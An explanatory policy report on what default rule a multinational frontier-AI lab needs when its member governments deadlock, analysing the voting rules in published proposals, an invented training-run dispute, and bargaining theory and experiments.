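# Freeze, continue or dissolve: what should happen when a joint AI lab's member states cannot agree

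## What a joint AI lab is and how its members can deadlock

A joint AI lab is a project that several governments fund and govern together to build frontier AI, meaning models at least as capable as the best that exist. Researchers have been proposing such labs since at least 2023, usually arguing either that no single country or company should control the most powerful systems or that most countries can't afford to build them alone. The members of a lab are in deadlock when the time allowed for deciding a question runs out and no proposal has the votes that the lab's rules require.

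When members deadlock, the lab's chips either keep running or somebody switches them off. The default outcome is whatever the lab's rules prescribe for a deadlock. The three main candidates are freeze (work stops until members agree to resume), continue (work goes on under the last agreed plan until members agree to change it) and dissolve (the lab ends, and the members divide what it owns). The most concrete draft of a joint lab so far has no rule for deadlock, and its voting thresholds make deadlock fairly easy to reach.

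### Training, weights and deployment

To make a model, a developer runs a learning program over an enormous body of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, a little at a time until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is why many proposals for joint labs address the risk of theft.

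A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as any that exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such runs as taking months and occupying a large fraction of a company's computing power. During a run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's full state from which it can resume.

The costs are large and hard to forecast. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading chip cluster would rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. They extrapolated from past growth rates and urged caution about the figures. They also noted that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic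 had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times their projection.

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, such as by opening it to customers over the internet or giving it to members' ministries. Releasing the weights goes further, because anyone with the chips can then run a private copy, and nobody can undo the release. Members can disagree about each step separately. A government might be willing to train and study a model but firmly opposed to selling access to it.

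### The proposals, and the nearest thing to a real lab

The oldest of the well-known proposals is MAGIC, the Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium, which dates from 2023 and would have been the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which came out of Oxford in November 2025, is for middle powers: countries with talent and some chips, but too small to keep up with the United States and China unless they pool resources. In January 2026 the research group Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for a US-led lab of democracies under the working name "Intelsat for AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in this plan AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, and do them more cheaply than people.)

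No joint AI lab was operating in December 2026, but one is planned. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. The lab will work on frontier models, starts with over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Each state's exact commitment is not yet settled, according to *IA*, a report by the Luxembourg news outlet Paperjam.

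Abecassis and colleagues projected that one leading training run in 2026 would cost roughly a billion euros, and that the leading cluster would cost about five times as much. EFAI may grow into a full joint AI lab, but so far it provides no example of governments voting on whether to stop a frontier training run.

The written proposals mostly lack detail on voting too. The Oxford blueprint calls for rapid decisions and "accountability without paralysis", but it has no voting thresholds. Forethought's plan includes thresholds and a draft treaty in plain English. The plan describes itself as a work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but it is still the best worked example available because its voting rules are specific enough to calculate with.

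### Who can pass what under Forethought's draft

The draft has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are allocated by equity, or ownership shares in the project. The US holds 52%, and the other eight founders together hold 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Another 10% goes to states "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies.

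Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The document's main text also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the treaty appendix does not.

How much that omission matters depends on whose equity actually votes, which the draft only partly settles. Companies can buy shares but get no vote. Whether the states in good standing vote is unclear: they receive equity, but the draft reserves seats on the board of governors for countries with more than 1% of the investment. And if unsold shares carry no votes, the count will shift as outside countries buy in. The possibilities look like this:

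| Whose equity votes | US share of votes | US plus all eight other founders | Does the US alone reach two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 52% | 67% | No, it needs 14.7 more points of equity |
| Founders' and buyers' (all of them countries) | 57.8% | 74.4% | No, it needs 8 more points of equity |
| Founders' and good-standing states' (companies buy the whole 23%) | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| Founders' only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

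In the first row, the US and all its founding partners together exceed the two-thirds threshold by a third of a percentage point. One average-sized founder voting no would block the proposal unless outside shareholders made up the difference. In the last row, the US can pass the proposal alone. It can do so once 22 of the 48 percentage points it doesn't own carry no vote, because 52 is two thirds of the remaining 78. So under the appendix wording, the same treaty could give the allies something close to individual vetoes or no say at all, depending on who buys shares.

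The second condition removes most of this instability. Two thirds of nine founders is six, so the US always needs at least five partners, and any four founders can block a major decision even if together they own only 7 or 8% of the project. The US can block too, because the others never hold more than 48% of the votes. The missing condition is probably a slip, because Forethought wrote the appendix to spell out the main text's proposal, whose stated aim is to put meaningful constraints on US power over the most important decisions. The slip matters because the treaty is the part that states would sign.

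Both versions of the list of major decisions include deploying a model and releasing its weights. The longer one, in the appendix, adds others, such as choosing the company to do the work, expelling a state from good standing and amending the treaty. Neither includes starting a training run. Read literally, the lists make a run an ordinary decision, so the US could start or continue one with its own 52%.

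The appendix also provides a partial check by requiring members to agree, by supermajority, on a responsible scaling policy. This document sets in advance which safety measures a developer must have in place before moving on to more capable models. Members who dislike a planned run could therefore fight over the policy instead. But the draft doesn't specify whether development waits or goes ahead if no version of the policy gets a supermajority, so the default outcome is again unspecified.

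Forethought provides no rule for what happens when a major decision fails. The outcome is sometimes obvious, as when a proposal to release the weights fails and the weights stay where they are, but it is much less obvious for work already under way. Forethought also sets no time limit on votes, so no one could say exactly when a disagreement had become a deadlock. Members could try to add the missing rule later, but amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so they would need the same supermajority they had just failed to reach.

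The gap is a little surprising because the plan is modelled on Intelsat, whose founding agreements had a rule for failed votes. Intelsat was the organisation through which the US and its allies built a global communications satellite network from 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how its voting worked. The US began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. For some of these, covering satellites and related facilities, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch for 60 days but couldn't block it permanently if the US won over the other three.

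That device lowers the requirements for a decision until one can pass, rather than freezing, continuing or dissolving anything. It does this by taking the veto away from one particular group, which the members of an AI lab might find much harder to accept than the members of a satellite network did. It also doesn't settle what happens during the 60 days. Most Intelsat decisions were unanimous in practice, so its history is fairly weak evidence of how such a rule works when members strongly disagree.

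### The running case: day 60 of 120

The chapters that follow use one invented case, built on Forethought's nine founders. Their lab is training a model on 100,000 chips in a run that should take 120 days. The case differs from the draft only in requiring the double majority, two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, for both training and deployment. Without that change, the US could settle any dispute about training by itself, and there would be no deadlock to study.

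The scale is realistic for a group of governments. McNeil reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) that the European Union wants seven sites with at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips each, roughly four times as powerful as its current data centres. According to the count Abecassis and colleagues used, the G7 countries other than the US had the equivalent of only 79,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in October 2025, against more than a million in the US. If each chip in the invented lab sustains 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, the whole run comes to about 10^27 operations, which is also the threshold above which Forethought's treaty would forbid members to train a model without the project's approval.

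By day 60 the run has used 144 million chip-hours, half its budget. Engineers test a checkpoint and find that the model is much better at breaking into computer systems than anyone had forecast. Five founders, including the US, want to continue. They think the finished model will be easier to evaluate than a half-trained one, and they don't expect developers outside the lab to wait. Four founders want to stop until somebody can explain the result. The members debate for as long as the rules allow, then vote.

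These countries could plausibly split this way. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of a new international body to supervise them. As Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, while the US, the UK and Japan did not. Those three may not have opposed the call (the British prime minister was planning to broker a separate agreement), but all seven countries are founders in Forethought's draft, and they did not all sign a call much milder than an order to halt a billion-dollar computation.

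In the invented lab, a motion to continue the run gets the support of five of the nine founders, one short of the six it needs. If all equity votes, the motion may well fail the equity vote too, since the US and four average-sized partners hold only 59.5%. A motion to stop the run gets four founders and the US opposes it, so it fails both the founder count and the equity vote. With the chips still on, the members have refused both to authorise the second half of the run and to end it.

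## What freezing, continuing and dissolving mean in practice

Any group whose members must agree before it acts will sometimes fail to agree, so its rules need to cover what happens then. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, the political economist Ostrom (2005) called this part of the rules the "no agreement" condition and distinguished four types: existing arrangements stay as they are, nobody gets anything, chance decides, or an outside rule or person decides. Continue belongs to the first type. Dissolve is close to the second, though members would leave with something. Freeze falls between these two types, because the lab and its rules survive but members get none of the new models they are paying for.

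Ostrom described experiments from 1979 in which Grether, Isaac and Plott had committees share out airport landing slots by unanimous agreement. If a committee failed to agree, one of three defaults applied: members kept their existing slots, received a random allocation, or had to accept a transfer from the biggest holders to those with few or none. The results depended strongly on which default applied. Ostrom suspected that under unanimity no other assumption matters as much as the default, and complained that very few theorists state which one they assume.

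### The default nobody wrote

There is still a default when a plan omits the rule, as Forethought's does. On Ostrom's account, where no rule applies, participants can do whatever is physically possible, and the physical situation determines the combined result of their actions. In a lab, the outcome then depends on who can reach the equipment.

Forethought's plan would put half the computing power in the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The switches and the encryption are meant to stop the US from seizing the project, but they would also determine what happens in the deadlock on day 60. Without a written rule, the run would continue by default until somebody used a switch. If one government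 can do that alone, which the plan leaves open, any of the four objectors could end the run. Restarting it would mean loading a checkpoint, and if the encryption covers checkpoints, that would take six founders when only five are willing, so the run would stay frozen.

### Who has to find the votes

A default also determines which side has to build a majority. Ostrom's example is a county council split two to two over whether to allow the sale of alcohol, with a chair who can break the tie. A chair who likes the present law can abstain if a tie keeps the law in place, but has to vote if a tie would change it.

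The UN Security Council went through a much larger version of this in September 2025. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had lifted UN sanctions and included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them, which France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the resolution got four of the nine votes it needed. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A second attempt that month also failed, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

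If the default had been reversed, so that restoring the sanctions required a resolution, the same fifteen governments with the same opinions would have left the sanctions off. The nine states that voted against relief would have been just enough to pass a resolution, but Russia and China had both voted for relief, and either could have vetoed it.

Under a freeze, the five founders of the invented lab who want to finish the run must win over a sixth, plus some outside shareholders if all equity carries a vote. Under continue, the four who want to stop must win over two more founders, including the US, which can block any motion by itself.

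### What each default does to the lab

"Work stops" and "work goes on" are too vague to put in a treaty. A usable definition has to cover at least the current training run, planned future runs, models already in service, the model weights, and members' promise not to train frontier models elsewhere.

| | Freeze | Continue | Dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current run | Engineers save a checkpoint and stop | Goes on to day 120 | Stops when the lab closes, unless a successor takes it over |
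| Planned runs | Wait for a vote | Start on schedule if the last agreed plan includes them | Members drop them or start their own |
| Models in service | Stay in service, but the lab releases no new ones | Stay in service, and approved releases go ahead | Each member needs a copy or a licence, or loses access |
| Weights | The lab keeps them and releases nothing | The lab keeps them and goes on training | Members divide, deposit or delete them |
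| Promise not to train elsewhere | Still binds | Still binds | Ends, unless the treaty makes it outlast the lab |

The last row is easy to overlook. Forethought's draft lets the project approve a member's own run above the 10^27 threshold, with oversight to check that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. That approval isn't on the list of major decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the US use its 52% to approve a run of its own while the joint lab was frozen, and the other eight founders would stay bound unless the US voted to release them too.

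Freezes also differ in how much they stop. The strictest kind switches off all the lab's chips. A narrower kind halts only the work that makes models more capable, and lets testing and safety research continue. The four objectors in the invented lab would presumably want the narrower kind, because they want the surprising test result explained, which is hard to do without running the model.

The difficulty is separating capability work from everything else. One approach is to set limits by the amount of computation, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have the US and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It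 would leave training below 10^22 operations unrestricted, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23. Running a model doesn't count as training, so people could keep using and testing existing AI.

The hypothetical lab's cluster would reach 10^22 operations in 100 seconds and 10^24 in under three hours. With limits that low, its staff could test the checkpoint all year but could hardly train anything, and some safety experiments require training. Scher and colleagues address this by letting a technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the body's head considers safe.

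"Continue" is at least as ambiguous. If it only means finishing the current run, it amounts to a delayed freeze, because it expires on day 120 and leaves the lab with a finished model and no authority to start another run.

If a freeze means holding computing power constant, the lab can still start new training runs of the same size, but their results will improve over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a run would achieve as much as one three times as large a year earlier.

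The most expansive version of continuing is to follow the lab's planned growth path. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise sixfold between 2026 and 2028. If the lab planned to keep pace and its members deadlocked early, they could end up owing several times as much for something they no longer agreed on.

Dissolution can take effect immediately or after a notice period. Immediate dissolution releases every member from its promises on the same day. A notice period gives members time to divide the chips and secure the weights, but the rule must also establish whether the lab freezes or continues the training run in the meantime.

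A treaty deadline can unintentionally raise the same question. Under Forethought's interim treaty, members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but there is no fallback if they can't agree. The interim treaty might then continue, or it might lapse and end the lab too.

### Stops and endings that are not defaults

If members vote to stop a run, the chips are turned off, just as they would be in a freeze. But the members can attach terms to their decision, such as which tests the model must pass before the run resumes. A default freeze has no such terms unless somebody wrote them in advance. A failed motion isn't a deadlock as long as there is still time to propose something else.

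An emergency stop responds to a danger rather than a disagreement. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until that body considers it safe to continue. A lab could give its chief safety officer the same power. The default would matter only if lifting the stop required a vote and the members couldn't agree.

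When one member withdraws, the lab normally survives. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty describes a twelve-month notice period, during which the remaining parties can act to ensure that the departing state doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. But when the departing member is big enough, withdrawal is close to dissolution. If the US left Forethought's lab, half the computing power would be on US soil, and the US would have provided more than half the founding investment.

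Members can also pass the decision to an outside panel or arbitrator, which is Ostrom's fourth type. This leaves open whether the chips run while the panel deliberates, and the panel may split too. Scher and colleagues give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. After that, the complaint can go to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the US and China and acts by consensus. If either accuses the other, the accused is also one of the two judges, so presumably there is no ruling.

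### Hard cases

When a training run is half finished, "keep things as they are" has two meanings. It can mean following the members' last agreement, which was for a 120-day run, and therefore finishing the run. But every further hour of training changes the weights, so keeping the half-trained model as it is means stopping. A default rule that "the status quo continues", with no further detail, therefore doesn't settle the invented case.

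Suppose the lab already sells access to an older model, and someone finds that wording requests a certain way gets it to write working attack code. To fix this, the lab has to train the model a little more and then replace the version in service. A freeze on all training and deployment would forbid both steps and leave the flawed version running, which is probably the opposite of what those who voted for the freeze wanted. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid this problem, at least for small repairs, because training below 10^22 operations needs no approval. A lab's rules could include a similar exemption, or could require the lab to withdraw any model it isn't allowed to fix. If the lab is dissolved, there may be no one responsible for the repair.

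When member states cannot agree, a motion to stop a training run and a motion to continue it can both fail. Many committees treat a failed motion as changing nothing, so the run would go on after the motion to stop failed, even though the motion to continue failed as well. If the outcome depends on which motion fails, whoever words the motion can determine the outcome. The default therefore has to apply to the activity itself. For example, the rules could require a current authorisation for training, or let training continue until members revoke its authorisation.

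Members may also disagree about whether a deadlock exists. Before the first vote on Iran, Russia's representative objected that there were no legal, political or procedural reasons to invoke the snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Even after the Secretariat had restored the sanctions list, Russia and China held that nobody had validly activated the snapback. Governments can live with such a dispute because some can enforce sanctions while others don't, but a cluster of chips is either training the model or not. So a lab's rules would have to name the person who declares a deadlock, start the time limit without anyone's consent, and specify how the chips may be used while members argue about the declaration.

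### Opposite defaults in one treaty

The treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't include a joint lab, but its Article III is unusually explicit about deadlock. If the Executive Council can't reach consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted". For example, if China proposed raising the ceiling on training from 10^24 to 10^25 operations and the US refused, the ceiling would stay at 10^24. The treaty would continue unchanged, so frontier training would stay frozen.

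If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the ceiling immediately. Suppose a new training method makes runs of 10^23 operations dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the ceiling tenfold to match. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either government can veto it. Unlike in the first case, deadlock would then loosen the rules, because the ceiling would go back up to 10^24 even though nobody had shown that the new method was harmless.

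The time limit presumably exists to keep one official from rewriting the treaty. As an odd side effect, an emergency tightening of definitions would lapse if the Council failed to act, while a routine one would survive, because the technical body's routine changes stand unless a Council member vetoes them.

Scher and colleagues defended consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But consensus makes it just as hard to tighten them, and a fixed ceiling becomes looser as training methods improve. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after two years of deadlock a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 at the start. That is more than twice the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, which should slow this loosening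 but probably not stop it.

The default also depends on whether a run has started. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations can't begin without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a disagreement blocks it. Once started, it continues unless the technical body orders a pause. Either government can veto that body's decisions, so a disagreement could leave the run going.

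## How the default shifts bargaining power between members

On day 60 the invented lab's members have passed nothing, but several possible agreements would still give each side a good part of what it wants. How much each side can insist on depends on what the default would leave it with if there were no deal. Economists have worked out how this works fairly precisely, at least for two parties who know what they want.

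Applying their models means reducing the nine founders to two members, a cautious one (A) and an eager one (B). This simplification is fairly realistic. A is whichever of the four objectors is easiest to win over, and B is roughly the US, because no motion passes without it.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to cooperate. Nash listed properties that a sensible outcome should have, rather than modelling offers and counteroffers. No other available deal should be better for both people. If their situations are symmetrical, they should do equally well. Removing options that they wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the result. The only outcome with these properties is the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains, where each gain is measured from what that person gets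 without cooperation.

When the two can pay each other in money, the result simplifies to equal gains. If a deal is worth S in total, and A and B would get a and b without one, then:

A's share = a + (S − a − b)/2

B's share = b + (S − a − b)/2

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a deal between members A and B is worth 100 units. The units stand for everything the members value, including safety, money and access to a better model. Under a freeze, which A doesn't much mind, A gets 30 and B gets 10. If the run continues, A gets 10 and B gets 40. If the lab dissolves, A gets 15 and B, which has more chips at home, gets 35.

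| Default | A without a deal | B without a deal | Left to share | Split after a deal (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60/40 |
| Continue | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35/65 |
| Dissolve | 15 | 35 | 50 | 40/60 |

A 60/40 deal might pause the run for a month of testing and then finish it. A 35/65 deal might finish the run on schedule but keep the model inside the lab until it passes the tests. In both cases the members avoid the default, and B gets a finished model while A gets some safeguards. But switching the default from freeze to continue moves a quarter of the deal's value from A to B.

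The formula for A's share can also be written as (S + a − b)/2, so only the difference between a and b matters. A member can therefore benefit from a default it dislikes, as long as the other side dislikes it more. The objectors would presumably prefer a narrow freeze, which allows safety testing, to a strict one. But suppose the strict freeze is worth 25 to A and nothing to B. A then gets 62.5 and B gets 37.5, which is slightly better for A than the 60/40 split under the narrow freeze. Some governments may therefore push for a default they would hate to see used when they negotiate the treaty.

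### Leaving is different from waiting

The table treats all three defaults the same way, which is only partly right, because they involve two kinds of payoff that affect a bargain differently. Under freeze and continue, members who can't agree remain in the lab together, and each receives its impasse payoff, meaning what it gets while the disagreement lasts. A member that leaves, or whose lab is dissolved, receives its exit payoff instead.

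*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) linked Nash's formula to models of haggling in which two parties take turns making offers. Either impatience or the risk that the talks will break down pushes them to agree. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, but the "no deal" payoffs that belong in the formula depend on which pressure applies.

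When two sides take turns making offers, each offers the other just as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. If each round of delay cuts the value of a deal by 10%, the first to propose gets 52.6% of the gain and the other side gets 47.4%. The advantage of going first shrinks toward zero as the rounds get shorter.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), shows that the more patient side gets a larger share of the gain. If A discounts the future at half B's rate, A takes two thirds of the gain, and the split under a freeze becomes 70/30 instead of 60/40. The eager member of an AI lab is probably the less patient one, so assuming equal division may overstate its share under a freeze.

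Suppose the lab is frozen, the members are heading for a 60/40 deal, and B threatens to leave. If B would get 35 outside the lab, A can ignore the threat, because B gets 40 by staying. If B would get 50 outside, the threat is credible and A has to match it, so the split becomes 50/50. An exit payoff therefore sets a minimum for a member's share. It affects the split only when it exceeds what the member would get by staying, whereas every change in an impasse payoff moves the split.

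If B's payoff from leaving the lab rose from 35 to 50, A would lose 10 units if the default were to freeze. A would lose nothing if the default were to continue, because B already gets 65 in that case, which is more than it would get by leaving.

A frozen lab is in much the same position as a factory on strike. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein argued that in wage talks during a strike, the bargaining formula should use what each side receives while the strike lasts. The wages workers could earn elsewhere matter only if they would leave.

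A dissolve default changes this by making the exit automatic. If the lab ends whenever time runs out, no member has to choose to leave or judge whether a threat is serious. The payoffs of 15 and 35 then go directly into the formula, which gives the 40/60 split in the table.

There is also a middle case, in which the lab is frozen but might break up in any given month. Under the survey's formula, each member's no-deal payoff amounts to a weighted average of its payoff from the impasse and its payoff from a breakdown. The weight on breakdown is its monthly probability divided by the sum of that probability and the monthly rate at which members discount the future. If both rates are 5%, the two payoffs count equally. A's no-deal payoff is then halfway between 30 and 15, and B's is halfway between 10 and 35, so each has 22.5 and they split the deal 50/50. A freeze therefore gives the cautious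 member much less leverage when everybody expects the lab to break up, and in this example its advantage disappears.

### What people do in experiments

Many economists used to put exit payoffs directly into Nash's formula. With a freeze and an exit payoff of 35 for B, that method would give B 52.5 units instead of 40. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this approach in the laboratory against the prediction that an exit payoff matters only to someone who would really leave. The second prediction performed well.

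Later results fit the theory less well. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied several features of the bargaining at once, including patience, exit payoffs and the chance of a breakdown. The data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions, and players often wasted some of the available value. Players with no exit option demanded more than the theory predicted. Behaviour tended to shift in the predicted direction, but by only 48 to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

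Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, tested the effect of no-deal payoffs. They had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Participants first spent five minutes turning letters into numbers, and the 15p they earned for each coded word became their payoff if they reached no deal. Some pairs then had two minutes to exchange offers freely. In other pairs, both people made one demand at the same time, and they got only their no-deal payoffs if the demands totalled more than £10.

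The participants exploited their positions less than Nash's formula predicts. When neither person's no-deal payoff exceeded £5, differences in those payoffs shifted the agreed splits by about 68% of the predicted amount with free offers, and by only 25% with single demands. Roughly half of the agreements in these cases were even splits. When one person could get more than £5 without a deal, an even split would have cost that person money. Even splits became rare, and the shift rose to 87% of the predicted amount with free offers and 72% with single demands.

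None of the invented lab's no-deal payoffs exceeds half the total, so it resembles the cases with weaker responses. In theory, A loses 25 units when continue replaces freeze as the default. At the rates that Anbarci and Feltovich measured, A would lose about 17 units with free offers or 6 with single demands. Governments might exploit their positions harder than students with £10 at stake, but they also often settle near the middle, for instance on the number of days a pause should last. The direction of the effect seems fairly well established, but its size in a dispute between governments is unknown.

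Every pair in Aberdeen could have gained from a deal, yet 20% of those exchanging free offers and 38% of those making single demands failed to reach one. So a joint lab will probably operate under the default some of the time, even if all its members would benefit from agreement.

### When one side writes the motion

Committees often vote yes or no on a motion somebody has written, without haggling over its terms. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a proposer who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters accept any offer that is at least as good for them as the default, so the worse the default is for them, the more the proposer can demand.

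The pace of training can be measured on a scale from 0, with every chip off, to 100, with the lab training as fast as its equipment allows. A's ideal is 20, enough for some safety experiments, and B's is 80. Each prefers a pace closer to its ideal and votes yes if indifferent.

Suppose member A's ideal is 20 and member B's is 80. If the default is 0, B can propose 40 and win, because 40 and 0 are equally far from A's ideal. If the default is 100, A can propose 60 and win, because 60 and 100 are equally far from B's ideal. If the default is 80, B already has what it wants and refuses any change.

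| Default pace | Result if B writes the motion | Result if A writes the motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

A default pace between 20 and 80 stays in place, because any change would make one of the two members worse off. Outside that range, an extreme default helps the proposer. If B is the proposer, a default of complete shutdown therefore protects A poorly, because A ends up with a pace of 40. A default of 20 would have given A exactly what it wanted.

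The earlier result that a strict freeze strengthens A holds when both sides can make offers, because A then benefits from B's impatience to end the freeze. When only B can propose, A's bargaining power depends on how much A itself wants to escape a total shutdown. A rule giving every member, or a neutral official, the right to propose motions may therefore matter nearly as much as the default.

School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence of how a default affects bargaining power. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed levy, the fallback was often zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept spending at no less than the previous year's level, before inflation. Voters could still only accept or reject the district's proposal, but rejecting it now had tolerable consequences. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that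 the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

The initial default can stop mattering if the proposer can keep making proposals, with each successful one becoming the default for the next vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved that under a fairly broad condition on voters' preferences, such a proposer always gets its favourite outcome, whatever the initial default was. This can't happen on the simple scale above, since A would refuse anything faster once the pace reached 40. But a real dispute would also involve testing, budgets, staffing and access, and a chair could try to assemble a different majority at each step. This would be harder in a lab where the US or any four founders can block a motion than in a legislature that decides by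 simple majority.

The five eager founders also have the advantage of needing only one of the four objectors. How much that helps depends on how they negotiate. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein described a seller with a single item and two possible buyers. Say the buyers value it at 100 and 120. If the seller announces prices to both and hears both counteroffers, competition pushes the price to about 100. If the seller telephones them one at a time, the price is only about 60, half of the higher valuation and the same as if there were no other buyer.

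The eager founders need only one of the four objectors to change its vote. An open offer to all four would make them compete and accept less. If the founders instead negotiated privately with one government at a time, that government could hold out for roughly what it would get as the only objector. The objectors could protect themselves by promising to vote as a group, but each would be tempted to break the promise and collect the whole reward.

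### Waiting the other side out

In the basic bargaining model, two parties who know each other's situation agree immediately, because each can work out how the talks would end and delay would only hurt them. Real negotiations are often slow, and a common explanation is that neither side knows how much delay hurts the other.

A government can gain a lot by seeming patient. In a version of the model where each side loses a fixed amount with each round of delay, the side that loses less takes all or nearly all of the gain, however small the difference. A government desperate to end a freeze therefore has good reason to act as though it could wait for a year. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein showed that when these losses are hidden, many different outcomes are consistent with rational play. They thought a full explanation of bargaining delays was still out of reach.

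Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied the case of a country with an unsustainable budget deficit, where everyone knows that somebody will have to pay to close it. Each social group waits in the hope that the others will pay, which economists call a war of attrition. In their account, the deficit is closed only when one group concedes and bears a disproportionate share of the burden.

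It makes sense for a member to wait another day as long as the chance that the other side will concede that day, multiplied by the gain from not being the one to concede, exceeds what the member loses from the day's delay. Suppose the side that holds out will get 60 units and the side that concedes will get 40, a difference of 20. Under a freeze, B loses 1 unit each day and A loses only 0.2. B should therefore hold out only while it sees at least a 5% daily chance that A will concede, while A can hold out on a 1% chance that B will.

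Together they lose 1.2 units a day, so after 17 days they have lost more than the 20 units they were fighting over. Neither side can recover what it has already lost, and each may still think the other is about to give in. A freeze can therefore last much longer than anyone intended, even if everyone prefers every plausible deal to it.

Under continue, delay favours the eager side because training goes on while the members talk. With 60 days left in the run, B can get its way by asking for another round of expert advice, then a ministerial meeting, then a redraft, until the run finishes on day 120. It doesn't have to win the argument or refuse to negotiate. A also has less to gain from stopping as the talks go on, since a stop would prevent 60 days of training at first but only 10 by day 110.

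Governments may try to prove that they won't give in by ensuring they would lose something by backing down. For example, they may promise their parliament that the run will never resume without a full explanation of the test result. This can go wrong if both sides do it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein described a model by Crawford in which the parties make demands without knowing how much they will lose by retreating from them. Some negotiations end in deadlock, and increasing that loss doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely. Public promises might therefore produce a freeze that no member would have chosen, or lead a member to use a kill switch because it said it would.

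### When today's vote sets tomorrow's default

So far we have assumed that the default is fixed. But in a lab that continues under "the last agreed plan", every successful vote also changes the default for the next disagreement.

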